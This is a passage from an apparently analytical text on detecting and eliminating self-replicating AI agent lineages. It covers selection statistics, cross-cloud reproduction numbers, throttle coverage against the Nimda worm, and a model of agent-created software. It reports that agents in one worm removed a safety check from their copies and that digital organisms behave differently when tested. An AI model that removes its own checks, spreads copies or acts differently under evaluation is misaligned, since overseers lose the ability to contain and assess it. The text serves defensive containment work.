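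The same reasoning gives a quick check for a single trait. In a neutral population of constant size, a trait's expected share stays the same, so a trait that starts at 1% has only about a 2% chance of reaching 50%. If an investigator chose one trait in advance and watched it rise that far, selection would be a good explanation. But someone who follows 100 such traits should expect about two to reach 50% by chance, so a trait picked out afterwards because it rose is weak evidence of selection.

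A neutral baseline does not show which traits helped a successful variant. Counting how often each trait is used, as Bedau and Packard did, helps identify them. If agents never open a note, the note probably isn't helping them. It is better to measure how often copies reproduce in the running population than in a separate test, because digital organisms have evolved to behave differently when tested.

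Uneven detection can create a false impression of evolution. Suppose two variants are equally common, but defenders find 90% of one and 45% of the other. The first then appears twice as common. If defenders improve their test for the second variant, its apparent share will rise even though the population hasn't changed.

The agents in Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes removed a faulty safety check from their copies, so the worm could have been a useful test of these methods. With a full record of descent, the researchers could have tracked the share of copies without the check in each of their 15 runs and compared it with simulations that kept the same births and deaths but chose parents at random.

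### Why clean-up has to cover every connected system

Clean-up succeeds when the average copy makes fewer than one successor in total, including those on systems the defender does not control. Suppose a lineage is spread across two clouds, and each copy makes an average of 0.8 new copies in its own cloud and 0.4 in the other. That is 1.2 in total, so the lineage grows by 20% a generation. But a provider that counted only the successors its local copies made in its own cloud would find an $R$ of 0.8 and conclude that the lineage was dying out.

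If one provider doubles its removal rate, copies in its cloud make half as many successors, 0.4 at home and 0.2 in the other cloud. The growth of the whole population now depends on this matrix, in which each column shows where the copies from one cloud place their successors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population eventually changes each generation, is about 0.95. The lineage shrinks, but 1,000 copies would take about 125 generations to fall to one. If both providers double their removal rates, the factor is 0.6 and the same decline takes about 14 generations. If each copy in one cloud could make an average of 1.2 successors there without copies arriving from the other cloud, no amount of removal in the other cloud would eliminate the lineage.

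Twycross and Williamson tested partial throttle coverage against the Nimda worm on 16 machines. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it down. With three quarters covered, it reached about half the machines in the same time and had still not reached all of them after 70 minutes. It failed to spread at all only when every machine had a throttle. Nobody was removing the worm, so even one unprotected machine could keep trying to infect the others.

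With half the machines protected, the worm's traffic fell by more than half, and with three quarters protected, it fell to about a tenth. Partial protection can therefore reduce the damage long before it is broad enough to stop the spread.

Canale and Soulis reach a similar threshold for unapproved software that AI agents create inside a company. In their model, the stock of such software, $X_t$, changes each month according to

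$$X_{t+1}=(1-\delta+\sigma\phi)X_t+\rho A_t$$

Here $\delta$ is the share that the company retires each month, $\phi$ is the share that can create more software by itself, and $\sigma$ is how fast it does so. The last term is what employees' agents add. The stock grows exponentially if $\sigma\phi$ is greater than $\delta$, or equivalently if $R=\sigma\phi/\delta$ is above 1.

In their illustration, $\sigma\phi$ is 0.10, so raising the retirement rate from 5% to 15% a month lowers $R$ from 2 to about 0.67. Growth stops, but the stock settles at ten items per employee because people's agents keep adding more, much as operators kept adding to Mirai. Eliminating the stock would also require reducing these additions. The parameters are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of $\sigma$, so their model identifies what a company should measure but does not show that any company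 is above the threshold.

A single sweep is rarely enough, even a thorough one. Suppose defenders find and remove 95% of 100 copies and then relax, so that $R$ returns to 2. Each original copy has a 5% chance of surviving the sweep, and each survivor has an even chance of founding a lasting lineage. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.05\times0.5)^{100}\approx92\%$$

Incomplete removal can also select among the survivors. If defenders keep $R$ below 1 everywhere after the sweep, the five or so remaining copies will die out without anyone having to find them all at once.
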